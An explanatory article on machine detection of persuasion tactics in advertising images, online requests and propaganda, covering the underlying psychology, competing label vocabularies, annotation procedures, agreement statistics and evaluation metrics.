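# Detecting persuasion tactics in advertising images and text, and what it tells us about manipulation by AI

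## What does it mean for a computer to detect a persuasion tactic?

Persuasion-tactic detection is a machine-learning task in which a model takes a message, such as an advertisement, a news article or a turn in a conversation, and names the recognisable techniques its creator used to try to change what people believe or do. Researchers took the names from social psychology and marketing, which have studied persuasion systematically since the 1920s. AI systems now write advertisements, recommend products and talk people through decisions. They can produce persuasive messages faster than any person can review them, and can tailor each one to its reader, so outsiders have no single advertisement to inspect.

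An advertisement for running shoes might show a woman laughing as she runs along a beach, with the headline "Two million runners can't be wrong" and a line at the bottom that reads "Was $120, now $84. Sunday only." *Persuasion Strategies in Advertisements* (Kumar, Jha and colleagues, 2022) defines 20 labels for advertising images, and a reader trained to use them would find at least four tactics here. The headline is social proof, which offers other people's choices as evidence about the product. The old price is an anchor, because $84 looks cheap beside $120. "Sunday only" is scarcity, and the laughing runner is an appeal to emotion. A second trained reader might also label the "two million" as trustworthiness, because that label's definition covers numbers and statistics.

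These labels do not depend on whether the claims are true. "Sunday only" is a scarcity appeal even if the shoes still cost $84 on Monday. Whether a false deadline makes the advertisement manipulative is a separate question that depends on how manipulation is defined, which is disputed.

### The psychology behind the labels

Most of the background comes from two theories from the 1980s, which Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) credited with inspiring most of the persuasion research of their day. Both start from the observation that nobody has time to scrutinise every message.

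The first is the elaboration likelihood model. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) defines elaboration as the extent to which a person thinks carefully about the information relevant to an issue. People who are both motivated and able to do this judge a message by its arguments, which is the "central route" to attitude change. When motivation or ability is low, attitudes depend more on cues such as an attractive endorser or the sheer number of arguments, which is the "peripheral route". The two routes are the ends of a continuum, and cues matter less as scrutiny rises. The model also predicts that attitudes formed by the central route last longer, resist counter-arguments better and are a better guide to behaviour.

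Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann (1983), in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, tested the idea on an advertisement for a fictitious disposable razor called Edge. They gave 160 undergraduates a booklet of twelve advertisements. Half the students expected to choose a razor as a gift and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The other half expected to choose a toothpaste and read that Edge was on trial far away. The advertisement gave either strong reasons to buy (twice as many close shaves as the nearest competitor) or weak ones (it floats, with a minimum of rust), and its endorsers were either two sports celebrities or two unknown Californians.

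Students then rated the razor on a scale from −4 to +4. The celebrities raised the average rating from about 0.4 to 1.5 among students with no stake in razors, but made no reliable difference among those about to choose one. Strong arguments raised ratings in both groups, by about 0.9 points in the first and 3.1 in the second. The celebrities had no significant effect on how likely students said they were to buy the razor. The pattern of ratings matches the model's prediction, but the study tested one invented product in one sitting, so the sizes of the effects mean little outside the classroom.

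Detection is harder because, in the theory, a tactic doesn't always work by the same route. In an earlier study of a shampoo advertisement, attractive endorsers mattered as much to involved students as to uninvolved ones. Petty and colleagues later suspected that the endorsers' hair had served as evidence that the shampoo worked. Petty and Cacioppo make the same point with an imaginary cigarette advertisement that shows a couple riding through mountains above a list of twenty reasons to buy. An older smoker may weigh what the list says about health. A teenage smoker who cares about image may treat the rugged scenery as the relevant information, while a teenage non-smoker may be impressed simply by the number of reasons.

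In *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, Chen and Yang (2021) sort eight tactics found in written requests by the kind of thinking they call for. They put scarcity and emotion among the simple cues, and credibility among the appeals that readers must judge on their merits. Source credibility is a standard example of a simple, or peripheral, cue, but one of their examples is a borrower who has already repaid two loans, which is highly relevant to a lender. The sorting is best read as a guess about how a typical reader would process each tactic.

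The second theory is the heuristic-systematic model. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, distinguishes systematic processing, in which people work through the arguments, from heuristic processing, in which they apply simple rules learned from experience, such as "experts know best" or "consensus implies correctness". Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015), in *A Theory of Heuristic and Systematic Information Processing*, also explain when people switch. People want a certain degree of confidence in a judgement, and they try heuristic processing first because it takes less effort. If they are still not confident enough, and have the time and knowledge to work through the arguments, they begin systematic processing.

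An experiment with a fictitious answering machine, the XT-100, showed that both kinds of processing can run at once. Participants read a favourable description that came from either *Consumer Reports*, a respected product-testing magazine, or a Kmart promotional pamphlet. Those with little reason to care relied on the source and ignored the quality of the arguments. Those with good reason to care relied on the arguments when these clearly conflicted with the source. When source and arguments agreed, both had an effect. When the arguments were mixed, the source influenced how participants thought about them. Chaiken and Ledgerwood contrast this simultaneous processing with the elaboration likelihood model, whose routes they call mutually exclusive. Petty and Cacioppo's own chapter is less strict, describing a continuum and a trade-off.

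Detection researchers also draw on the psychologist Robert Cialdini, whose work is closer to a practitioner's list than to a theory of how people process messages. *Harnessing the Science of Persuasion* (Cialdini, 2001) described six principles of influence, and *The Science of Persuasion*, a page on his Influence at Work site, now lists a seventh, unity. Several of these principles are Chaiken's heuristics under other names. Authority is "experts know best", and social proof is the consensus rule.

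| Principle | What it relies on | An advertising example |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People repay what they receive | A charity encloses a small gift with its appeal |
| Scarcity | People want more of what they can have less of | "Sunday only" |
| Authority | People follow credible experts | A dentist recommends a toothpaste |
| Consistency | People keep to commitments they have made | A gym invites readers to sign a fitness pledge, then offers them membership |
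| Liking | People say yes to those they like | A popular comedian presents a phone contract |
| Social proof | People follow others like themselves | A customer in the reader's situation gives a testimonial |
| Unity | People favour those who share an identity with them | A crisp brand ties its product to the national cricket team |

Some of the evidence behind the list comes from real campaigns. Cialdini reports that when the Disabled American Veterans organisation added free address labels to its fund-raising letter, the response rate rose from 18% to 35%. The tactic's name in a label vocabulary comes from cases like this one, but applying that name to another letter with a gift inside doesn't show that the gift will
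 also raise the response rate by 17 percentage points.

### Attempt and response

Kumar and colleagues divide successful persuasion into an attempt by the persuader and a response by the audience. They label only the attempt, and most detection work does the same. Annotators (the people who assign the labels) have to infer even the attempt, because they see the finished advertisement but not the advertiser's plans.

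In the razor experiment, both groups of students saw the same celebrities in the same advertisement, so a detector should label it as celebrity endorsement for both groups. That label is correct, but nobody could work out from it that ratings rose by about a point in one group and did not rise in the other.

Chen and Yang have data on both the tactics in a request and whether the request succeeded, which is unusual. Their annotators chose a tactic for each sentence in a sample of requests posted online. For whole requests, they recorded that 30.1% of the people asking for a free pizza on one Reddit forum got one, and 48.5% of those asking for a loan on another got the loan. They call this outcome the request's "overall persuasiveness" and use it as an indirect training signal for the tactic labels, assuming that success carries some information about the tactics in the text. This is a reasonable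 way to supplement a small set of labels, but a request can fail for many reasons unrelated to its wording, such as a shortage of generous readers that evening.

### The task and its scores

The input *x* is an image, a text or both, and the vocabulary is a fixed list of *K* labels. For each label *k*, the model outputs a probability *p*ₖ between 0 and 1 that the tactic is present. The system reports label *k* whenever *p*ₖ ≥ *t*, where *t* is a threshold. For the running-shoe advertisement, a model might give social proof 0.81, scarcity 0.74, anchoring 0.46 and guarantees 0.03. With a threshold of 0.5, the system reports social proof and scarcity but misses anchoring, which it would also report if the threshold were 0.4.

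One advertisement can use several tactics, so the probabilities need not add up to 1. Kumar and colleagues therefore pass each label's score through its own sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Softmax, the usual alternative, would force the probabilities to add up to 1, so a higher probability for scarcity would leave less for other tactics, such as social proof.

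Researchers score a model by comparing its output with annotators' labels, so a "correct" detection is one that matches human judgement. They usually measure how far annotators agree with each other separately, using a statistic called Cohen's kappa. Suppose ten advertisements can be labelled with emotion, scarcity or concreteness, which means facts and figures, such as the share of a day's vitamin C in a glass of orange juice. Annotators found emotion in six advertisements, concreteness in six and scarcity in one, and three of the ten carry two labels. At a threshold of 0.5, a model gives these results:

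| Label | Ads that carry it | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Concreteness | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| Scarcity | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | undefined | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| All labels pooled | 13 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.88 |

Precision is the share of detections that are right, which for emotion is 6 out of 7. Recall is the share of true cases that the model detected, which for concreteness is 5 out of 6. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low whenever either of them is low. Precision is undefined for scarcity because the model never detected it, and its F1 is zero by convention.

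The model never predicts scarcity, so it misses the one advertisement that uses this tactic. Most of the summary figures don't show this failure. The model gets 27 of the 30 yes-or-no decisions (ten advertisements times three labels) right, or 90%. Even for scarcity alone, it is right on nine of the ten advertisements. The "micro-averaged" F1, which pools the counts for all three labels before calculating, is 0.88. Only the "macro-averaged" F1 is much lower, at 0.61, because it is the plain average of the three labels' scores and so gives the rare label equal weight.

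Top-k accuracy is even more forgiving. It ignores the threshold and counts an advertisement as correct if at least one of the model's *k* highest-ranked guesses is a correct label. Suppose the model's first guess is right for nine of the ten advertisements, and its second guess is right for the tenth. Top-1 accuracy is 90% and top-2 accuracy is 100%. The one advertisement with scarcity also contains facts and figures, so the model gets full credit for it by ranking concreteness first. Kumar and colleagues score their model this way, counting a predicted tactic as correct if it is among those the annotators chose.

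Lowering the threshold for a rare label can catch cases the model would otherwise miss, but it can also add false alarms. Suppose the model gave scarcity a probability of 0.30 on the one advertisement that has it, 0.35 on one that does not, and almost nothing on the rest. A threshold of 0.3 for that label alone finds the missed case and adds one false alarm. Recall rises from 0 to 1, precision is 0.5, and F1 rises from 0 to 0.67. A consumer agency looking for false deadlines would probably accept the false alarm, but a researcher counting how often advertisers use scarcity would get double the true figure. Neither should put much trust in the score, though, because it depends on a single true case.

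Researchers sometimes remove rare labels. Chen and Yang merged the uncommon tactics in each of their datasets into a category called "Other". In the loan request dataset, this category included scarcity, although one of their examples of scarcity, "Need this loan urgently", comes from the forum where the requests were posted.

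## How were theories of persuasion turned into lists of labels?

Researchers have to choose a set of labels before they can train a detector, and the persuasion theories of the 1980s do not include one. One of them, the elaboration likelihood model, explains when people think hard about a message but does not list the tactics an advertisement can use. Researchers therefore made their own lists, which differ a good deal between advertisements, online requests and political propaganda.

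### The labels in Pitt Ads

The advertising list builds on Pitt Ads, a dataset from the University of Pittsburgh. *Automatic Understanding of Image and Video Advertisements* (Hussain, Thomas and colleagues, 2017) describes the dataset, which contains 64,832 image advertisements for products and public causes. The researchers paid online workers to record what each advertisement was about, how it was meant to make viewers feel and what it was meant to make them do.

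To create the categories for topic and sentiment, the researchers first had some workers describe a small batch of advertisements in their own words. They then grouped the answers into 38 topics, such as cars or animal rights, and 30 sentiments. Many of the sentiments are feelings, such as "cheerful" or "alarmed", but "feminine" is closer to a style and "persuaded" is closer to a result.

For symbolism, the researchers used a distinction from media studies between an object in the picture and the idea it stands for. Workers drew a box around the object and named the idea, such as danger for a gun, freshness for icicles or adventure for a motorbike. They found symbolism in 13,938 images, about a fifth of the total, and the final list has 221 ideas.

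Workers also completed the sentence "I should [action] because [reason]". One wrote that they should buy Nike sportswear because "it will give me the determination of a star athlete". These statements give the content of an appeal but don't identify its type. Kumar and colleagues reproduce another example from the dataset, "I should eat at KFC because these athletes eat there". A psychologist could call that authority, social proof or liking, depending on what the athletes are doing in the picture.

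Hussain and colleagues also drew up a list of strategies. Five of them went through 100 advertisements each, adding any new strategy to a shared spreadsheet, and then merged the results into nine. An advertisement can be literal, or it can rely on symbols, cultural references, contrast, surprise or humour, or objects that look unreal. It can also show a person experiencing the product, transfer the qualities of one object to another, or imply a physical process. In one example of the last strategy, the hands of a clock crush a bear to suggest that time is running out for the species, which a marketer would call urgency. The nine strategies mostly describe what viewers must work out to understand the picture, and do little to explain why understanding it would change their minds.

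### Twenty tactics for advertisements

Kumar and colleagues labelled 3,000 of these images with tactics from psychology and marketing. The table lists their labels with shortened definitions. The examples that name brands come from the paper, and the other examples are imaginary.

| Group | Tactic | Definition | Psychology behind it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority and credibility | Guarantees | Reduces the buyer's risk | People try things more readily when they have less to lose | "Your money back within 60 days" |
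| | Authority | Shows expertise, power, awards or outside approval | Obedience to authority | A car maker displays a safety award |
| | Trustworthiness | Signals honesty through experience, numbers or a "trusted brand" | Credibility of the source | "Family bakers since 1911" |
| Social identity and proof | Social identity | Appeals to what others, or the viewers themselves, expect of them | Normative influence, or conformity | Old Spice: "Smell like a Man" |
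| | Social proof | Offers information from other people as evidence | Informational influence | A page of customer ratings |
| Reciprocity | Reciprocity | Gives something that creates a debt | Felt obligation to repay | A perfume sample glued to the page |
| Foot in the door | Foot in the door | Makes a small request, then a larger one | Wish to stay consistent | "Start with a free week" |
| Overcoming resistance | Overcoming resistance | Admits, postpones or defuses objections | Reactance, the urge to resist pressure | "Nobody likes the dentist. We know." |
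| Value and impact | Concreteness | Gives facts and statistics | Appeal to logic | "Washes 40 plates in 9 litres" |
| | Anchoring and comparison | Sets the product beside something else | Judgements drift towards a reference point | A rival's higher price in large type |
| | Social impact | Stresses a wider benefit | Identification with a company's values | Airbnb: "My home is funding her future" |
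| Scarcity | Scarcity | Presents the product as hard to get | Reactance, and rarity as a clue to quality | "Last twelve seats" |
| Anthropomorphism | Anthropomorphism | Makes a brand or product seem human | People feel closer to humanlike things | A car with a smile |
| Emotion | Amazed | All seven emotion labels share one definition: looks, feelings and other features that take little thought | Peripheral cues | A truck drives up a waterfall |
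| | Fashionable | | | A model in a long coat, with no text |
| | Active, eager | | | A sprinter leaves the blocks |
| | Feminine | | | Perfume among pink petals |
| | Creative | | | Microsoft: computer mice form a balloon |
| | Cheerful | | | A family laughs over breakfast |
| | Further minor emotions | | | A faded photograph stirs nostalgia |

The table has 20 rows, seven of them in the emotion group. A twenty-first label, "unclear", sits outside the nine groups and covers advertisements that are not in English or whose tactic nobody can identify. "Active" and "eager" share a row, but annotators counted them separately, so a chart in the first version of the paper has 22 labels. A diagram in the same version has 20 labels, but it separates "active" from "eager" and leaves out "feminine". The paper also puts the accuracy of random guessing at 6.25%, exactly one in sixteen, which suggests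 that the trained model chose from a shorter list. The dataset has about twenty labels, but anyone comparing results on it needs to know which list a model used.

The chart also lists "customer reviews" and "reverse psychology", apparently in place of social proof and overcoming resistance. Both names are much narrower than the definitions. "Two million runners can't be wrong" is social proof but not a customer review, so an annotator working from the narrower name might well miss it.

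### Requests made in good faith

Chen and Yang drew on the same psychology but studied posts that ask strangers for help. The posts came from Kiva, a site where people make interest-free loans, and from the two Reddit forums for requesting pizzas and loans. They used eight labels. Evidence covers concrete facts, impact covers what the help will achieve, and credibility covers grounds for trusting the writer. Politeness includes thanks and courteous wording. The others are emotion, commitment, reciprocity and scarcity.

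Three of these names also appear in Cialdini's principles or the advertising list, but with different meanings. In an advertisement, reciprocity means giving the audience something so that they feel obliged to give something back. In Chen and Yang's examples, the writer offers to repay, as in "I'll pay it forward with my first check". Scarcity in advertising is usually a shortage of the product, but here it can be the writer's own need, as in "I haven't ate a meal in two days". Cialdini's principle of consistency concerns promises the audience has made, but Chen and Yang's example of commitment is a persuader's statement, "I just lent to Auntie Fine's Donut Shop". A model that learns reciprocity from loan requests will mostly learn to find promises of repayment, which are rare in advertisements for products such as shampoo.

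After Chen and Yang merged the rare labels on each of the three sites, only evidence, impact and politeness remained as separate labels on all of them. This casts doubt on their claim that the list is generic and that others can easily apply it to new kinds of text. Kumar and colleagues thank Yang for help with their own list, which they describe as a superset of earlier lists for text, but it has no label for politeness.

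### Propaganda and fallacies

The third vocabulary comes from the study of propaganda, which already had its own lists. Clyde Miller described seven propaganda techniques in a 1939 address on how to detect them, and later authors added fallacies, or common errors of reasoning. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) reports at least 24 techniques in a textbook on argument and 69 on Wikipedia. The numbers differ mainly because some authors omit techniques or define one broadly enough to include another.

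That paper kept 18 techniques that occur in journalism and that a reader can judge from the article alone. The second condition makes annotation practical, but it excludes plain lying, which a reader often can't recognise without checking the facts.

SemEval, a series of competitions in which research teams test language-processing systems on the same data, then took up the list. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020) cut it to 14 by merging similar techniques that were rare in its articles. Dimitrov, Bin Ali and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, extended it to 22 for memes. Twenty of these can occur in text or pictures, and two, appeal to strong emotions and transfer, apply only to pictures. The paper numbers them in a single sequence, but they fall roughly into four kinds:

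| Kind | Techniques |
|---|---|
| Attacks on people and opponents | Name calling; smears; doubt about someone's credibility; whataboutism (accusing an opponent of hypocrisy instead of answering); reductio ad Hitlerum (linking an idea to a hated group) |
| Weak or misleading arguments | Straw man (refuting a distorted version of a view); causal oversimplification; black-and-white fallacy; red herring (changing the subject); appeal to authority; bandwagon ("everyone else is doing it") |
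| Appeals to feelings and values | Loaded language; appeal to fear or prejudice; flag-waving; glittering generalities (words such as "freedom"); appeal to strong emotions; transfer (projecting the qualities of one thing onto another) |
| Ways of wording a message | Slogans; repetition; exaggeration or minimisation; deliberate vagueness; thought-terminating clichés (stock phrases that close a discussion) |

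By 2023 the SemEval list had 23 techniques in six groups. *ExTax* (2026) names the groups as attack on reputation, justification, simplification, distraction, call and manipulative wording. The list emphasizes attack because it came from political writing, and political writers often want readers to think worse of someone. Most advertisers want readers to think better of a product.

### One advertisement under three lists

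Take the running-shoe advertisement described earlier, and suppose the advertiser adds "Only a fool runs in anything else." A careful annotator working from the published definitions would probably arrive at something like this:

| Part of the advertisement | Kumar and colleagues | Chen and Yang | Dimitrov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing runner | Cheerful or active | None, because the labels apply to sentences | Glittering generalities, or appeal to strong emotions |
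| "Two million runners can't be wrong" | Social proof, perhaps trustworthiness | Credibility, perhaps evidence | Bandwagon, perhaps slogan |
| "Was $120, now $84" | Anchoring and comparison | Evidence | None |
| "Sunday only" | Scarcity | Scarcity | None |
| "Only a fool runs in anything else" | None | Perhaps emotion | Name calling and loaded language |

An annotator using the propaganda list would label the insult and the appeal to the crowd but could not label the discount or the deadline, the parts most likely to hurry a shopper into buying. The advertising list covers both but has no label for the insult. Chen and Yang's list fits most of the sentences but doesn't cover the picture, and it classes the old price as a plain fact instead of an anchor.

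The Pitt Ads template would produce a different kind of record. One worker might write "I should buy these shoes because they are cheaper on Sunday", and another might give the reason as "because millions of runners wear them". Both would be right, but neither would have recorded the runner's mood.

### Labels that fit badly

In the foot-in-the-door tactic, the persuader makes a small request and, once the other person agrees, a larger one. A still image can present both requests in order, but it can't show that anyone agreed to the first. Kumar and colleagues' annotators nevertheless gave this label to 18 advertisements. Perhaps they saw offers such as "Start with a free week" and assumed that a request to subscribe would follow. That is a sensible guess about the advertiser's plan, but a free week could also count as reciprocity, because it is a gift, or as a guarantee, because it lowers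 the risk.

*A Video Is Worth 4096 Tokens* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2023) kept the label for video advertisements. A video can at least present the requests in order, but the viewer can't reply between them. The label fits conversations much better, because a transcript contains the two requests and the reply to the first.

The emotion labels have a different problem, which is that they probably came from online workers' descriptions rather than research on persuasion. All seven words also appear as sentiments in Pitt Ads. While "scarcity" names a reason to buy now, that the product may run out, "feminine" names a look that could accompany any reason or none. "Fashionable" could be either, since it might describe the style of a photograph or a promise that a coat will make its owner fashionable.

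Putting tone and argument in one list matters because most of the labels annotators assigned describe tone. In the first version of the data, emotions account for 2,419 of the 4,466 labels, or 54%, and concreteness for another 1,007. The twelve remaining tactics, including reciprocity, authority, scarcity and social proof, account for 892, or one label in five. Kumar and colleagues also found that "feminine" appeared most often in ads for beauty products, and that "eager" was common in ads for restaurants and fast-food chains. A model could therefore get many of the emotion labels right by recognising the type of product.

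Bhattacharyya and colleagues dropped the emotion labels from their tactic list and treated emotion as a separate task. They also removed guarantees and trustworthiness, which left 11 tactics and an "unclear" label. They asked annotators 15 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the video showed any customer reviews.

The questions improve on the original definitions, several of which describe an effect on the audience. The definition of scarcity begins "People assign more value to opportunities when they are less available", and the one for guarantees says that people try guaranteed products more often. An annotator can see a deadline or a money-back promise, but not whether it makes anyone want the product more.

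### Good faith and bad faith

The propaganda definitions require annotators to judge motives. *Findings of the NLP4IF-2019 Shared Task on Fine-Grained Propaganda Detection* (2019) acknowledges that intent is hard to prove and proposes looking for techniques in the language instead. Yet in the list for memes, obfuscation means words that are "deliberately not clear", a smear spreads "negative propaganda", and name calling is aimed at "the object of the propaganda campaign". Annotators taking this wording literally would have to decide that a message was propaganda before they could label its techniques.

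In practice, the labels also apply to ordinary messages. Dimitrov and colleagues illustrate the slogan technique with a meme that reads "Vaccines. It isn't always about you." A health ministry could have written that, and using a slogan doesn't show whether the meme's creator was dishonest.

Advertising lists tend to use more favorable labels than propaganda lists. An advertisement can earn the label "trustworthiness" by including the words "trusted brand", whether or not the firm is honest. Advertising lists also count a dentist who recommends a toothpaste as authority. Propaganda lists count the same dentist as an appeal to authority only if the advertisement offers no other evidence, so the label is a criticism of the argument. Social proof and bandwagon are also nearly the same tactic, though only the first name sounds respectable.

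One way round this is to record the technique separately from the judgement of whether it is acceptable. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) lists 31 techniques as acceptable, including social proof and expert endorsement, and 11 as coercive or distortive, including authority impersonation. But to tell a real expert's endorsement from an impersonation, an annotator has to find out who the expert is. This breaks the rule of judging every technique from the text alone, which made the propaganda list practical.

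### One vocabulary or several?

A shared vocabulary would let researchers compare advertisements with memes and news, and pool their examples of rare tactics. Pooling would help because only 5 of the 950 memes in the SemEval data have the label "bandwagon", and only 28 of the 3,000 advertisements have the label "customer reviews".

Some evidence suggests that a common core exists. *Change My View?* (2026) applied two lists to replies on a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. One list came from research on social influence. A language model proposed the other, which the researchers then edited. The two lists had similar broad categories, such as establishing credibility, using evidence and appealing to emotion, and the model's list had slightly more predictive power.

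*A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) compared the 23 SemEval techniques with its own list of 48 misinformation strategies. Thirteen of the techniques had a direct match, seven had a partial match and three had none. The paper attributes the difference between the lists to their material, because propaganda in the news need not be false, while misinformation often also fakes or degrades evidence.

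Long general lists also contain labels that annotators confuse or never need. *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?* (2026) gathered 45 candidate labels from Cialdini, a 1967 study of how people gain compliance, and other work, then cut them to 41 after a trial showed that several were hard to tell apart. Threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up 0.2% of the persuaders' turns in conversations about giving to charity. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) began with 50 candidates and ended with 14 categories. Three of the 50 never appeared in its two human raters' labels for 141 conversations.

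Separate lists avoid the unused labels, but they make it easy to mistake a difference in labels for a difference in behaviour. A researcher who found scarcity in advertisements and none in memes would learn very little, because the SemEval list used for memes has no label for scarcity.

The best compromise is probably a short core of shared labels, with extra labels for each setting. The core definitions would have to describe visible moves precisely enough to apply in every setting. For example, "offers other people's choices as evidence" covers both social proof and bandwagon without approving or disapproving of either. Reciprocity would need two labels, one for giving a gift and one for promising repayment. Tone would go in a separate field. Insults could be an extra label for politics, and price anchors an extra label for shops. Foot in the door would stay on the list for conversations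 but come off the list for still pictures.

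## How are ads labelled, and how far do people agree?

Researchers train a detector on some of the annotators' labels and score it against others, so confusion among the annotators affects both the training and the score. Kumar and colleagues describe their labelling in enough detail to follow it from the original images to the finished corpus.

### From a Google search to 3,000 labelled ads

Hussain and colleagues built Pitt Ads by searching Google for product types, brands and causes, such as "cosmetics", "Samsung" and "animal abuse". They collected about 220,000 images, or 190,000 after they removed duplicates. Online workers judged whether each of 21,945 of these images could be a magazine ad. The researchers trained a classifier on the answers and used it to filter the rest. They tuned it to keep 80% of the real ads, and about 85% of the images it kept were ads. The resulting 64,832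 images are varied, but they probably over-represent images that Google ranks highly and images that look like magazine pages.

Kumar and colleagues recruited four research assistants to label tactics in these images. They gave the assistants definitions and examples, and held a training session in which everyone labelled sample images and discussed disagreements. Assistants could label up to three tactics in each ad. If they saw more, they kept the three that covered the largest area of the image.

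The area rule disfavours tactics that appear in small print. In the running-shoe advertisement, the runner and the headline fill most of the page, while "Sunday only" is two words at the bottom, so an assistant who saw four tactics would drop scarcity. The rule probably removed few labels, because only 185 of the 3,000 ads ended up with three.

Two assistants labelled each ad, and a third settled any differences by majority vote. If one assistant chose scarcity and cheerful, another chose only scarcity, and the third chose only cheerful, each tactic would have two votes and the ad would keep both. Its final labels would be the same as if all three assistants had agreed on both tactics.

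The researchers used 2,500 ads to train the model, 250 to check it during development and 250 for the final test. For 250 images, they also marked the region where each tactic appears.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose Ana and Ben both check 100 ads for concreteness. Ana counts only facts that support a claim about the product, while Ben counts any number, including a price.

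| | Ben: yes | Ben: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: yes | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Ana: no | 14 | 66 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

They agree on 82 ads. If each had applied the label at random but at the same rate, both would have said yes to 6% of the ads (20% × 30%) and no to 56% (80% × 70%). Chance agreement is therefore 62%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62), or 0.53.

Kumar and colleagues had their assistants label the same 500 images and obtained an average kappa of 0.55. They do not say whether they averaged over pairs of assistants or over tactics. The standard version of kappa assumes one label per item, and they do not explain how they applied it to ads with several labels.

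They then divided 0.55 by 0.76, their figure for the highest kappa possible "given the unequal distribution" of labels. This adjustment, suggested by Jacob Cohen, who devised the statistic, gave 0.72, which they call substantial agreement.

In the example, Ben used the label 30 times and Ana 20 times, so they must disagree on at least ten ads. They could agree on at most 90% of the ads, which gives a maximum kappa of 0.74. Dividing their score of 0.53 by this maximum gives an adjusted score of just over 0.7.

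This division gives a generous score because it removes part of Ana and Ben's disagreement about what counts as a fact. The maximum kappa falls below 1 only when annotators use a label at different rates, as Ana and Ben did because of that disagreement. If they had both used the label for 20 ads, kappa could have reached 1, even though the labels would still have been uneven.

Rare labels do lower kappa, but in a different way. If Ana and Ben each find scarcity in two of the 100 ads but overlap on only one, they agree on 98 ads, yet kappa is 0.49. Because they use the label equally often, the maximum kappa is 1, so dividing by the maximum leaves it at 0.49.

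The adjusted figure measures only how well annotators agree once their different rates are taken as given, which could be useful if one annotator were simply stricter than another. But "substantial" comes from a conventional scale for ordinary kappa, on which 0.55 is "moderate". The unadjusted 0.55 is the better summary of how far the assistants agreed.

### Choosing which ads to label next

Labelling is slow, so Kumar and colleagues used a method called active learning to choose the ads the model was likely to learn most from. They trained the model on 250 labelled ads, ran it on the unlabelled ones, and labelled the 250 ads whose predictions were most uncertain. They then retrained the model and repeated the process until they had 2,500 training ads.

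Their measure of uncertainty was entropy, which is high when probability is spread evenly over many options. The model's probabilities for the tactics, *p*ᵢ, need not add up to 1, so the researchers divided each one by their total before calculating the entropy *H*:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ ÷ Σⱼ *p*ⱼ

*H* = −Σᵢ *q*ᵢ log *q*ᵢ

Here are two imaginary ads and a list of only three tactics, using natural logarithms:

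| Ad | Cheerful | Concreteness | Scarcity | After dividing by the total | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family laughing over breakfast | 0.72 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.39 |
| Crowded supermarket leaflet | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.375, 0.375, 0.25 | 1.08 |

The assistants would label the leaflet first and ads with one obvious tactic last. This is a sensible way to spend a training budget, but most of the 64,832 images were never labelled, so the corpus is a poor sample of advertising.

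The division can also make the method favour ads with many tactics, even when the model is confident about them. If the model gave all three tactics a probability of 0.95, it would be nearly certain that the ad used all of them. But after the division, each tactic would have a third of the total, and the entropy would be 1.10, higher than for the leaflet.

The finished corpus shows no clear sign of this. Ads in the training set carry 1.49 tactics on average, compared with 1.55 in the validation set and 1.45 in the test set. But the paper does not explain how the researchers chose the validation and test ads, and if they used entropy for those too, all three averages could be too high. Measuring how often advertisers use scarcity would require labelling a separate random sample.

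### What the labels show

Of the 3,000 ads, 1,719 have one tactic, 1,096 have two and 185 have three, an average of 1.49 per ad. The most common tactic is concreteness, which appears in about a third of the ads, followed by "eager" and "fashionable".

Some tactics rarely appear alone. Kumar and colleagues found that 92% of ads using scarcity and 91% of those using guarantees also used at least one other tactic. They suggest that many tactics use only the words or only the picture, which leaves room for another. For example, an ad can state a deadline in its text and show a smiling face in its picture.

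They used the Dice coefficient to see which tactics go with which products. It is twice the number of ads that contain both the tactic and the product, divided by the number that contain the tactic plus the number that contain the product. It runs from 0 to 1. "Eager" with fast food scores 0.59, "amazed" with vehicles scores 0.52, and "feminine" with beauty products scores 0.43.

Unlike kappa, the Dice coefficient does not correct for chance. The researchers also report a coefficient of 0.38 between concreteness and the presence of people. But if people appeared in 45% of the ads and had nothing to do with concreteness, the coefficient would still be about 0.38, because both are common. The link of 0.52 between "amazed" and vehicles is more believable, because neither is likely to be common enough to produce that figure by chance.

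### Agreement in other corpora

Annotators of news articles have a harder job, because they must find the relevant passage as well as name the technique. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* measured agreement with gamma, which accounts for both. Its two pairs of professional annotators scored only 0.24 and 0.28. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) cite these results as a sign that the task is difficult and subjective. They also report that the scores rose to between 0.39 and 0.74 after the annotators discussed their choices with a third person.

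The higher scores measure how closely each annotator matches the final labels, which that annotator helped to decide, rather than how closely two annotators match each other. *SemEval-2020 Task 11*, *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Memes* (2021) and *ProBel* (2026), which covers Arabic and English text, also compare annotators with final labels.

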